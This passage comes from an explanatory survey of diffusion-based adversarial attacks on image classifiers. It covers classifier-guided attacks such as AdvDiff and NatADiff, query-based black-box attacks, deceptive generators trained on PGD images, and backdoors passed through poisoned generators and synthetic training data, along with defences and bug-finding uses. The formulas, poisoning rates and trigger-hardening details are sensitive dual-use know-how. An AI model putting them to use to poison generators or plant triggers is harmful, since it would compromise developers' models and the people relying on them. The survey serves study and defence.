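Here p(yₐ | xₜ) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label yₐ for the current, partly denoised image xₜ, the gradient is with respect to that image, and s is the guidance scale. The program removes some noise using eps_adv instead of eps_y, then repeats the calculation on the slightly cleaner image. The label y keeps steering the image towards, say, a burger, while the classifier's gradient steers it towards something the classifier will classify as a banana.

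The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The gradient of log p(xₜ), which points towards more probable images, is approximately −eps_θ / √(1 − ᾱₜ). By Bayes' rule:

log p(xₜ | yₐ) = log p(xₜ) + log p(yₐ | xₜ) − log p(yₐ)

The last term does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. Taking the gradient of the rest and multiplying by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives the predicted noise minus the classifier term, with s equal to 1. The attack uses two labels at once, and adding their terms assumes the labels are independent given the noisy image. The attack also assumes that the classifier gives sensible probabilities for noisy images, but an ordinary classifier is not trained on them. Dai and colleagues found that, for this reason, guidance had little effect in the early, noisiest steps.

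### Too weak and too strong

The scale sets how far the classifier's gradient moves the estimate of each clean colour value. Suppose xₜ is 0.60 for one colour value, ᾱₜ is 0.25 and the predicted noise is 0.40. The estimate of the clean value is (0.60 − 0.866 × 0.40) / 0.5, or about 0.507. If the classifier's gradient is 0.05, a scale of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.515, which may be too little to change the classifier's answer. A scale of 1 moves it to 0.582. A scale of 10 moves it to 1.257, which is outside the valid range for a colour value, so the following steps start from an image unlike anything the network learned to denoise.

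In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off with 50 pictures at each setting. As the starting scale rose from 20 to 200, the share that ResNet-50 misread rose from 38 to 96 per cent, while FID worsened from 234 to 319. FID runs high with so few pictures, so these scores are comparable only with each other. The success rates include retries, as the program could try each picture up to five times and raised the scale after each failure.

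Strong guidance can also inflate the success rate. When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H, a large vision transformer, using randomly chosen wrong labels, the pictures contained obvious artefacts, which the team acknowledged caused some of the errors. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a guidance scale of 10 instead of the usual 0.7 covered the pictures in noisy texture. The guidance scales in the two studies can't be compared directly, because NatADiff, Collins and colleagues' method, first rescales the gradient to a length of 1.

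### Where three attacks add the adversarial term

AdvDiffuser, from 2023, applies a PGD-style perturbation to the image during denoising. Dai and colleagues argued that the denoiser treats much of this perturbation as noise and removes it, so the attacker has to use a stronger one, which degrades the image. In their own reimplementation, AdvDiffuser's images had an FID of 26.8 (lower is better), compared with 12.3 for the same type of generator without an attack. AdvDiff's images had an FID of 16.2 when it aimed for a particular wrong label and 22.8 when it accepted any wrong label. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because AdvDiffuser also accepts any wrong label.

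AdvDiff uses the guidance described above. In its version for samplers that add fresh noise, it multiplies the classifier's gradient by the variance of that noise, so the pushes shrink as the picture settles. It also changes the starting point. After finishing a picture, it calculates the classifier's gradient there, adds a multiple of it to the initial noise, and generates again, for five rounds in the ImageNet experiments. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.)

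NatADiff is based on errors that classifiers make on ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues examined which parts of such photographs pushed ResNet-50 towards the wrong answer. Snowbanks beside the road helped make it mistake a school bus for a snowplough, and a snail's shadow helped make it mistake the snail for a cockroach. Classifiers trained on similar data may learn the same misleading cues, so a picture containing such a cue should fool several of them.

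NatADiff therefore uses a second prompt that names both categories, such as "banana and burger", to bring in features of the wrong one:

eps_mix = eps_θ(xₜ, t) + w · (1 − μ) · v_y + w · μ · v_both

Here v_y is the change in predicted noise when the prompt names only the burger, and v_both is the change when it names both. With w = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, the burger prompt has a weight of 6.0 and the joint prompt 1.5. NatADiff then subtracts the classifier's gradient, but gives the classifier an estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy one. It also averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of that estimate, so a faint pattern that works only in one exact position has little effect. In some of the noisier steps, it repeatedly adds noise back and removes it to repair damage to the picture.

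The table compares the attacks when ResNet-50 supplies the gradient. Inception-v3 had no part in making the pictures, so its column measures transfer.

| Attack | Tested by | Misread by ResNet-50 (%) | Misread by Inception-v3 (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser, any wrong label | Dai and colleagues | 95.4 | 20.0 | 38.6 |
| AdvDiff, particular label | Dai and colleagues | 99.8 | 14.9 | 9.2 |
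| AdvDiff, any wrong label | Dai and colleagues | 99.5 | 42.7 | 9.6 |
| AdvDiff, random label | Collins and colleagues | 99.6 | 35.0 | 13.5 |
| NatADiff, random label | Collins and colleagues | 96.9 | 60.1 | 103.1 |
| NatADiff, most similar label | Collins and colleagues | 99.3 | 68.3 | 103.1 |

All three attacks nearly always fool the model that supplies the gradient. NatADiff transfers to other models much better than AdvDiff but takes over seven times as long. With random labels, the eight models that had not supplied the gradient misread an average of 51.8 per cent of NatADiff's pictures and 31.4 per cent of AdvDiff's. Mixing two categories accounts for only part of this advantage, since NatADiff's average was still 46.7 per cent without the joint prompt. Without the transformed copies, it was 42.4 per cent.

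Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff's guidance often amounts to adding a small perturbation to a picture the generator would have drawn anyway. They tested how fragile the attacks were by averaging ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey versions of each picture. AdvDiff's success rate fell from 99.6 to 35.2 per cent, while NatADiff's fell only from 96.9 to 85.7 per cent. This supports their argument, since small perturbations tend to fail when an image is shifted or its colours change.

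The remaining 35.2 per cent may have little to do with the attack. It is close to the share of AdvDiff's pictures that the other models misread, and even NatADiff's weakest setting gave a similar figure. Perhaps classifiers misread about a third of the pictures that Stable Diffusion draws from these prompts, even without an attack. The paper's baseline of 5.7 per cent comes from real photographs, so it can't show whether this is true. Unguided pictures from the same generator and prompts would be a fairer baseline.

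### Does the picture still show what the attacker asked for?

Raising μ makes NatADiff's pictures transfer better, but it can also change the correct answer. At a μ of 0.5, the other eight models misread 65.9 per cent of the pictures. Some of these pictures showed both objects and others showed only the wrong one, so the classifier's answer was at least partly right. Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 because they did not see this problem in the pictures they inspected at that setting.

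They then showed 22 people 60 pictures each and asked whether a picture contained the intended category, the wrong category or neither. Participants chose the intended category 91 per cent of the time, the wrong one 7 per cent and neither 2 per cent. The reported options did not include "both", although pictures containing both objects were a known failure of the method.

The study also used only 148 easily recognised categories of ImageNet's 1,000. This was reasonable, since untrained people struggle with categories such as dog breeds, but those categories are also the hardest cases for the attack that transfers best. That attack picks the wrong label whose name is closest in meaning to the right one, which may be a similar breed. A generator that borrows features from the similar breed could easily draw that breed instead of the intended one, and the 91 per cent figure does not rule this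 out.

Better transfer can also come with less resemblance to natural mistakes. Collins and colleagues calculated FID against a collection of real photographs that classifiers commonly misread. With random labels, NatADiff came closer to that collection than AdvDiff, scoring 77.3 against 92.4. With similar labels, where NatADiff transferred best, it scored 95.9, slightly worse than AdvDiff's 92.7.

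### Replacing the gradient with queries

Guidance needs the gradient of the target or of a surrogate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the gradient by querying the target during denoising. The method starts from the latent of a real photograph, but the estimate does not require one.

The attack inverts the photograph through the last five of 20 denoising steps. At the resulting latent, and again after each of the five steps back, it makes small random changes to the latent, decodes each result into a picture and asks the target for its probabilities. In the team's most effective version, the estimate is:

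g = (1/q) · Σₖ [ ( S(x + η · uₖ) − S(x) ) / η ] · uₖ

Here x is the latent, uₖ is a random direction, η is a small step and q is the number of directions tried. S is the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to its strongest wrong label. The estimate g adds directions that raise S and subtracts those that lower it. The attack then moves every number in the latent up or down according to the sign of g, as PGD does with pixels, by no more than 0.1 at each stage. It queries the target at six stages, so a limit of 60 queries per stage allows at most 360 per image, and a limit of 120 allows at most 720.

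Chen, Cheng and colleagues report that eleven ordinary classifiers correctly labelled an average of 89.4 per cent of the original photographs. After the attack, this fell to 21.3 per cent with up to 360 queries and 12.1 per cent with up to 720. The 87.9 per cent misread at the higher limit includes some images that the classifiers would have misread anyway. FID rose only from 57.8 to 59.6. The strongest transfer attack left an accuracy of 17.7 per cent and an FID of 72.0, though it did not query the classifiers.

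Four adversarially trained classifiers did no better. Their average accuracy fell from 83.2 per cent to 15.5 per cent with the lower limit and 9.6 per cent with the higher one, with an FID of 59.2. Hardening a model can make images from a surrogate less effective, but this attack queries the hardened model directly and finds the errors that remain. All four were Inception-type networks, so the result may not hold for other designs. Among the ordinary classifiers, the attack's success varied widely by design. With up to 720 queries, two networks kept 22.4 per cent accuracy, while the two Mixers fell below 5 per cent.

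The team also tried guiding the picture with the diffusion model's own knowledge of categories. At each step, they used one extra query to steer it towards the target's current second choice. At the stronger setting, average accuracy fell further, to 6.1 per cent on the ordinary classifiers and 5.5 per cent on the hardened ones, but FID rose to almost 68. A milder version of this guidance, used without the changes to the latent, left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 85.2 per cent, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the query-based changes to the latent.

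The attack requires a target that outputs its probabilities. The team also adapted an older attack that uses only the predicted label. With 360 queries, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for the probability-based attack. With 7,200 queries it was less effective, leaving accuracy at 45.2 per cent. The extra queries moved each picture closer to the original photograph and to the point where the label changes, so rounding the colours to save the file often restored the correct answer. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes this kind of attack harder but does not prevent it.

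### Using only a text prompt

The simplest approach leaves both the generator and its sampling unchanged. The attacker writes a prompt, generates pictures and keeps those that the target model misreads, without needing gradients. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat attacks that use an off-the-shelf diffusion model this way as a separate category.

Sato and colleagues studied such prompts in a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR 2024. *MAGIC* (2024), which builds on their work, describes the procedure. An attacker starts with a prompt for an object such as a stop sign and identifies the features people use to recognise it: its shape, colour, lettering and pattern. They then rewrite the prompt to remove some of these features, for example by asking for a stop sign that is blue or has no text. Detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene, still reported stop signs in many of the resulting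 pictures, while people tended not to notice anything suspicious.

Here the vision model detects an object that people do not see, whereas most of the attacks above make it fail to recognise one that is visible. Researchers had earlier produced abstract patterns that classifiers confidently labelled as familiar objects. A text-to-image model can put the misleading features into an ordinary-looking scene instead.

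*MAGIC* links the effect to the possible cause that NIST mentions, features that predict a label but mean nothing to people. A diffusion model trained on many pictures of stop signs may reproduce such features even when the prompt removes the obvious ones. Some pictures are detected simply because they still look a lot like stop signs. If a detector labels a blue octagon with white lettering a stop sign, that is a debatable mistake at most. A detection proves less when the prompt leaves more recognisable features in place, so a person needs to judge each picture, including when developers use prompts to search for a model's mistakes.

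## What happens when a generator is trained on adversarial images?

A diffusion model trained on adversarial images can learn their alterations along with their content, so its ordinary outputs may also fool a classifier. Beerens and colleagues call such a generator a deceptive diffusion model. It gives developers an easy way to produce adversarial images, but an attacker could also harm people who download such a generator or unknowingly train one on data they have not checked.

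### An experiment with handwritten digits

Beerens and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their classifier was a small convolutional network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits, and it labelled 99.02 per cent of the test images correctly.

They first trained a diffusion model on the unaltered digits and their labels so that it could generate a requested digit. The classifier's prediction matched the requested label for 99.5 per cent of the outputs.

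They then attacked all 60,000 training images with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. The attack had an ℓ2 budget of 2, meaning that the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes could not exceed 2. If the changes were spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel could change by 2/√784, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untargeted attack succeeded on 86.5 per cent of the images. The team trained a new diffusion model on these 51,918 images with their original labels, so a 3 misclassified as an 8 was still labelled 3.

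The team used this model to generate 100 new images of each digit. The classifier misread 93.6 per cent of them, including every 9, compared with 0.5 per cent of those from the generator trained on clean digits. The new generator's rate is higher than PGD's 86.5 per cent, but that doesn't make it the stronger attack, because it was trained only on PGD's successes.

Beerens and colleagues describe the outputs as convincing, but they did not ask people to label them, so the 93.6 per cent may include some badly drawn digits. They measured image quality with a version of FID based on their own classifier, and found that the generated digits were about as far from clean digits as the PGD images were. This suggests that the generator imitated the PGD images well, but it does not show how either set looks to people, because PGD had targeted the same classifier.

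### Why ordinary sampling is enough

AdvDiffuser and similar attacks need the classifier's gradient while they make each picture. A deceptive diffusion model does not, because PGD has already used the gradient to prepare the training data. Training then minimises the squared error of the predicted noise, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average. Putting that prediction into the formula for the estimated clean image gives:

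x̂₀ = E[ x₀ | xₜ, y ]

This is the average of the training images with label y, each weighted by the probability that the noisy image xₜ came from it. Early in denoising, many images contribute and their perturbations partly cancel. Near the end, only images very similar to the emerging picture have much weight, and if all of them contain PGD perturbations, so does the average. A network that followed the formula exactly could only reproduce its training images, but real networks follow it approximately, which lets them draw new digits with new perturbations.

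This works only if the perturbations have a pattern that the network can learn. Beerens and colleagues looked for one in the confusion matrices, tables that record how often the classifier gives each label to images of each digit. For each digit, they calculated the correlation between the classifier's answers on PGD images and its answers on generated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.79 for 3 to 0.98 for 5, and eight of the ten were at least 0.88. The training data did not include the classifier's wrong answers, so the generator could have learned the typical errors only from the perturbations.

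The correlations may have another explanation. If this classifier usually labels damaged 9s as 4s, PGD and a generator that simply draws damaged 9s would produce the same error. Each correlation is also computed from only ten pairs of numbers, so one very common error can make it high.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

An attacker may be able to tamper with only part of a training set, which is a form of poisoning. Beerens and colleagues replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the clean digits with their attacked versions and trained a new generator on each mixture. If every training image has equal influence, the result should be a weighted average of the clean and fully poisoned rates. For a poisoned share p:

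misread share ≈ p × 93.6% + (1 − p) × 0.5%

With 20 per cent poisoned, this gives 18.7 + 0.4, or about 19.1 per cent. The measured figure was 16.8 per cent.

| Training images poisoned (%) | Linear estimate (%) | Outputs misread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| 40 | 37.7 | 35.4 |
| 60 | 56.4 | 53.8 |
| 80 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| 100 | – | 93.6 |

All four measured rates are two to three points below the estimate. Each comes from 1,000 images and one training run, so chance could explain any one gap, though all four are in the same direction. The nearly straight line also suggests that the generator draws some digits with a full perturbation and others with none. If it had given every digit a weakened perturbation, a small share of poison would probably have caused very few errors.

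*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) hides a logo in a text-to-image model's training images so that the model draws it unprompted. It found a looser relationship between the share of poisoned images and the share of outputs with the logo. In two tests, the logo appeared in 10.5 and 14.3 per cent of outputs when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, and in 45.0 and 39.7 per cent when all of them were.

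If the effect is proportional, slight contamination of the data adds few errors. By the linear estimate, poisoning 1 per cent of the digits would raise the misread share from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent.

The experiments used small greyscale images of digits and a single classifier, both to make the attacks and to judge the results, so it is unknown whether the generated digits fool other classifiers. Beerens and colleagues suggest using such images to train more robust classifiers, but did not try it. The version they published in 2025 reports the same main results and adds a link to the code, but omits the appendix with the exact rates for partial poisoning.

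### Larger images

In the closest follow-up, *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, Beerens and Higham (2025) altered Stable Diffusion v2 directly instead of poisoning its training data. They had it draw pictures of one category, such as the tench, a kind of fish, and passed them to an Inception-v3 classifier. They used the classifier's gradient to adjust the generator's parameters to increase the classifier's error. The adjustments used only the last ten of 20 denoising steps, which mostly add detail, and they capped the total change to the parameters. Afterwards the generator ran as usual, with no adversarial step.

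The share of tench pictures that Inception-v3 recognised fell from 90 to 3 per cent, and the share of English springer spaniel pictures fell from 98 to 28 per cent. The other eight categories, each with its own altered generator, were much more resistant. Recognition of chain saws fell from 94 to 87 per cent and of French horns from 100 to 98 per cent. The average across all ten categories fell from 83 to 58 per cent. Beerens and Higham suggest that some categories need larger changes to the parameters, which might make the pictures worse.

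At 83 per cent accuracy, Inception-v3 misread about one in six pictures from the unaltered generator. This supports the earlier suspicion that some apparent successes of diffusion attacks are errors the classifier would have made anyway.

This experiment shows that someone who controls a generator can make it produce deceptive 768-pixel colour images, at least for some categories. It didn't test whether poisoned training data would do the same at that size. It also used the same classifier for tampering and testing, and the claim that people could not tell the pictures apart rests on the researchers' own inspection.

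### A misread output and a planted trigger

A deceptive generator harms classifiers that already exist. Its picture of a golf ball is an adversarial image as soon as it is finished.

A tampered generator can also plant a backdoor in classifiers that are later trained on its images. A backdoor is a hidden association, learned from poisoned data, between a pattern (the trigger) and a category the attacker chose. The generator's pictures of golf balls look normal and existing classifiers recognise them, but each picture contains the trigger. A new classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the trigger with golf balls. The attacker can then add the trigger to a photograph of a church, and the new classifier will label it a golf ball.

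A trigger can also control the generator. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a diffusion model with an image such as an outline. They intended the model to produce an explicit picture chosen by the attacker whenever the guide image contained a small logo. Poisoning 1 per cent of about 1,000 training pairs made the attack succeed 64 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. So the proportional effect in the digit experiment does not carry over to triggers, because about ten examples can be enough to train a model to respond consistently to a distinctive signal.

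### Passing a trigger through synthetic data

Developers who are short of photographs sometimes download a diffusion model to generate extra training images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trigger can survive this process. The attacker adds a trigger to the training images of one category, leaves every label correct, and trains a diffusion model on the result. The developer prompts this model with ordinary category names, mixes the generated images with an equal number of real photographs, and trains a classifier on the mixture. The attack succeeds if adding the trigger to real test images makes the classifier assign them to the attacker's category.

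The main test used CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so the poisoned category made up a tenth of the synthetic images and 5 per cent of the mixture. The table compares poisoning through the generator with adding the trigger directly to the classifier's training photographs at the same rate. In the last two columns, only half of the poisoned category's images contained the trigger.

| Attack success rate (%), from Lu and colleagues | Direct, all | Through generator, all | Direct, half | Through generator, half |
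|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| LC | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |

SIG, a simple pattern of stripes, passed through the generator intact. Narcissus and COMBAT, which depend on finer detail, lost more of their effect. Halving the amount of poisoned data weakened every trigger more on the generator route, because a generator trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images reproduces the trigger less consistently.

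The user would have little reason for suspicion, because adding the poisoned images appeared to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Classifiers trained on the fully poisoned mixtures labelled between 94.2 and 94.4 per cent of the test images correctly. The figure was 93.8 per cent for a classifier trained only on real photographs and 94.5 per cent for one that also used images from a clean generator.

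Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their first attempt, with COMBAT, had a success rate of only 2.5 per cent. Stable Diffusion compresses images before it processes them, which blurs fine patterns, and its denoiser tends to smooth away what remains. The team therefore replaced COMBAT's separate pattern for each image with a single averaged one that survives blurring. They also added loss terms to keep triggered images distinct from clean ones and to stop the trigger from spreading to other categories. With these changes, the success rate on 256-pixel images in ten categories reached 46.5 per cent for COMBAT and 63.7 per cent for SIG.

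The fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics card. Training a generator from scratch on 200 categories took 393 card-hours, though on different hardware. Its success rates were 51.6 per cent for the modified COMBAT and 66.8 per cent for SIG. The comparison is somewhat biased towards fine-tuning, because the team used stronger triggers when testing the fine-tuned version. The COMBAT trigger was two and a half times as strong as in the generator's training data.

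In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to traffic signs. They tampered with generators so that some pictures of one category contained a magenta square, then trained classifiers only on the generated images. When the pictures were otherwise correct, the attack succeeded on 28.4 per cent of German signs and 64.4 per cent of North American ones. These rates fell to 17.6 and 28.6 per cent with DDIM, the faster sampler that users are more likely to choose.

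Versions that also produced pictures of the wrong category worked better. In one of them, the attack succeeded every time, although only 2.7 per cent of the requested category's pictures contained the square, or about 27 of the 1,000 in the training set. With DDIM, the share was slightly higher, at 3.9 per cent, but the attack succeeded only 53.8 per cent of the time. The number of triggered pictures is therefore a poor predictor of how well a backdoor will work. Aiken and colleagues chose a magenta square so that a program could count it, but a real attacker would want a trigger that is harder to see.

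### When the generator weakens the trigger

Generating new images can also remove a backdoor, but it can amplify the trigger too. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, put a visible trigger on photographs from several categories, relabelled them all as one target category, such as garbage trucks, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the poisoned set. When they poisoned 10 per cent of the set, the trigger appeared in roughly half of the training images labelled "garbage truck" but in 73.4 per cent of the images generated for that label.

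Even so, classifiers trained on the generated images were often much less vulnerable to the attack than those trained on the original poisoned set. With 1 per cent of the original set poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 87.1 to 0.7 per cent for one trigger. At this low poisoning rate, most of the generated images with a trigger did show garbage trucks. The generator had in effect corrected the labels, so a classifier could rely on the truck rather than the trigger.

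The protection was uneven. With 5 per cent poisoned, the same trigger still succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time, and a second trigger on another dataset succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time with only 1 per cent poisoned. The protection also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to nine points with 1 per cent poisoned.

These results are compatible with the Data-Chain Backdoor. Attacks that use relabelled photographs depend on a mismatch between picture and label, which the generator tends to repair. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using triggers designed to work with correct labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) identifies a further obstacle for attackers who add such triggers to images after generating them. An untampered classifier is more confident about generated images of the target category than about real ones, so the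 trigger contributes less and existing pixel triggers become less effective.

### Checking a generator and its images

Many generators come from sources that nobody has vetted. Lapid and Dubin counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone could upload a model with little or no verification. A record of which generator made each synthetic image would let a developer remove the images and retrain if that generator were found to be compromised, but it would not reveal that someone had tampered with the generator.

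A deceptive generator is fairly easy to catch if the developer has the classifier it targets. The developer can request labelled images from the generator and compare the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on images from a trusted generator. With 20 per cent of the digits poisoned, the rate would be 16.8 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. A generator with a planted trigger passes this test because classifiers label its images correctly.

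Measures of image quality may not help either. Lu and colleagues' SIG generator had an FID of 9.5, against 9.0 for a clean one. They describe its Inception Score, another automated measure, as close to normal too, although it was 16.0, against 10.0 for the clean generator. A developer could notice that difference only by comparing the generator with a clean one of the same design.

People often miss subtle tampering as well. In *Silent Branding Attack*, participants viewed 25 poisoned and 25 original images and detected few of the poisoned ones. The AI model GPT-4o flagged poisoned images about as often as it wrongly flagged originals. Participants and GPT-4o both easily spotted logos that were simply pasted in.

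Automated detectors may detect poisoning better in a generator's outputs than in its training data, because amplification makes a trigger more common. Pan, Yao and colleagues ran three detectors on both sets of images and measured the chance that each would rank a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The chance was higher for generated images in all 54 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.1 percentage points. In the best case it rose from 87 to 99 per cent. These tests did not include the faint triggers that Lu and colleagues used.

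Two defences applied to the finished classifier failed in Lu and colleagues' tests. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, but no amount of pruning stopped the attack while preserving accuracy. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that pushes images towards one category, and it failed to flag the compromised classifiers.

Aiken and colleagues instead tried to reconstruct the trigger from the generator with a method called ELIJAH. On German traffic signs, at least 13 of 15 attempts at every setting found a pattern that made the magenta square appear more often than usual. On CIFAR-10, the best setting succeeded in six of 15 attempts, and two of the four settings never succeeded.

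Synthetic data can carry triggers even when no diffusion model made it. *InkDrop* (2026) describes attacks on dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, and reports that triggers in those images can persist through training. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes it is still unclear whether backdoors spread in the same way, or are as easy to detect, in flow-based generators, which learn a continuous path from noise to image, as in diffusion models.

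## How do developers use generated images to find a model's mistakes?

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs they have kept out of its training. These photographs may include few examples of unusual combinations, like a fly on a flower or a bench in a swimming pool, but an image generator can produce hundreds. Developers choose a category, generate varied pictures of it and collect the ones the classifier misclassifies. People check that these pictures show what the prompt asked for. Developers then group the real errors by a cause they can describe, generate more pictures to test that cause, and retrain the classifier.

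The prompt supplies the label, so nobody has to label each picture. But the label is only right if the generator drew what the prompt described.

### From single errors to a cause

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal automated much of this procedure with existing models. They generated images with Imagen, captioned them with Flamingo, and tested a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. In one test, they prompted Imagen for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and measured how often the classifier made a serious error, meaning that its top three labels included neither the correct category nor a closely related one.

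Flamingo then wrote captions for the misread pictures. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background. Each of these details might explain the error, so the program added them to the original prompt, generated new pictures and compared the error rates. A description z is a possible cause of errors in category y if:

P( f(x) ≠ y | z, y ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | y )

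Here f(x) is the classifier's label for picture x. The program also looked for a shorter description with a similar effect by testing each sentence of a caption separately and dropping adjectives. For flies, the result was "it is on a flower".

| Category → wrong label, from Wiles and colleagues | Added description | Any serious error (%) | This wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11 → 0.64 | 0.00022 → 0.0032 |
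| Fly → bee | It is on a flower | 0.48 → 4.11 | 0.0014 → 0.72 |
| Crayfish → chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.93 → 6.31 | 0.00047 → 1.73 |

Wiles and colleagues estimated that finding one failure takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and the classifier. At the rates in the table, finding one serious error on a fly takes about 210 images with the plain prompt and about 24 with the flower prompt. Finding a particular wrong answer takes many more images. With the plain prompt, the team generated 1.4 million images of flies to find 20 that the classifier labelled as bees, but with the flower prompt they needed only 2,800 to find the same number. Guiding the generator towards a wrong label would find errors faster, but developers could no longer use the results to measure how often errors occur without an attack.

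Even without guidance, these rates do not predict errors on real photographs. The classifier failed on 8 per cent of the fly photographs in ImageNet's test set, compared with 0.48 per cent of the generated flies, probably because Imagen generates more typical flies. The increase in failures when the flower appears is more informative than either rate.

A suspected cause might also apply only to images from one generator, so the team repeated the test with DALL·E 2. The classifier called nine of 30 flies on flowers bees, but none of 30 plain flies. The team also used five ResNet-50s to test 36 other pairs of category and wrong label on photographs from Google Images. The clearest case was robins, 1.1 per cent of which the models called hummingbirds, rising to 10.3 per cent when the search specified robins in flight. For 30 of the 36 pairs, however, the models never made the error being tested,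 with or without the added description in the search. Each search supplied only about 100 photographs, so the absence of errors neither confirms nor rules out the suspected causes for those pairs.

The search can also miss a stronger cause of errors. For Persian cats, it identified green backgrounds as a cause, but prompting for a cat walking in snow produced five times as many images that the classifier mistook for snow leopards. The search missed this because Imagen seldom generates a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow. Even when a search like this finds no weaknesses, the classifier may still have some.

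### Keeping the hard pictures as a test set

Developers can also save difficult pictures and use them to compare models. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of object with various backgrounds, textures and materials, from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labelled between 94 and 96 per cent of these pictures correctly, well above its 74.6 per cent on ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, the team kept only pictures that four classifiers all mislabelled. People then removed those that did not clearly show the object, which left 4,835 pictures.

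| Accuracy (%), from Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B) | 86.8 | 72.9 |

The last three models answer questions in words, so the team asked them to choose between the right category and the wrong one that CLIP rated highest. LLaVA scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Because these models had only two options, their scores are not comparable with those of the classifiers above them.

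The scores are low mostly because of how the images were selected. When Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs in the same way, the CLIP model in the table scored 11.1 per cent on them, which is lower than its score on ImageNet-D. The test set shows that different models share weaknesses, but not that they misclassify most generated pictures.

LLaVA-NeXT, the newest model in that comparison, dates from early 2024. *GenSyn10* (2026) provides a more recent set of 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's ten categories, generated by FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, and tests 17 classifier designs. It also tests how well classifiers tell real pictures from generated ones. Accuracy on that task fell by roughly 4 to 18 percentage points when the generated pictures came from a generator left out of training. Object-recognition results from one generator may also not hold for another.

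*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, including Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025 and the older GPT-4o mini. The program compresses a picture into a grid of codes, each standing for a small visual pattern, and replaces the most common codes to alter the picture. It also rewords the question. The main test counts a failure only if the model answers correctly after either change alone but wrongly after both. On these models, the method found 112 to 250 such failures per 1,000 combined tests. Because the program tries many variants of each picture and question, these figures are not ordinary error rates.

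Developers can also test models on photographs altered without a generator. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with patterned masks, colour changes and other visible edits. The attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2-G, at an average rate of 10.3 per cent, and SigLIP 2, released in 2025, came close. Larger models generally did better. Six people also labelled 25 pictures at each of several strengths of one mask. They scored above 93 per cent at every strength, while most of the models compared with them became much less accurate as the mask got stronger.

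### An example from driving

Developers can also use adversarial guidance to generate test scenes for driving systems. LiDAR, a laser sensor used on many driverless cars, measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Software can arrange these measurements as a range image, in which each pixel is a distance instead of a colour. A segmentation network then gives every pixel a label, such as road, car or building. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) generated range images that such networks mislabelled.

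Their diffusion model takes a map of labels from a real scene and draws a matching scan. In the second half of the 50 denoising steps, the program decodes the latent z, calculates the loss of a segmentation network called CENet against the map, and moves the latent to raise that loss:

z ← z + s · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent, and s is the guidance scale. Starting halfway gives the scene time to take shape. The team also generated an unguided version of each scan from the same starting noise, so any difference between the two comes from the guidance.

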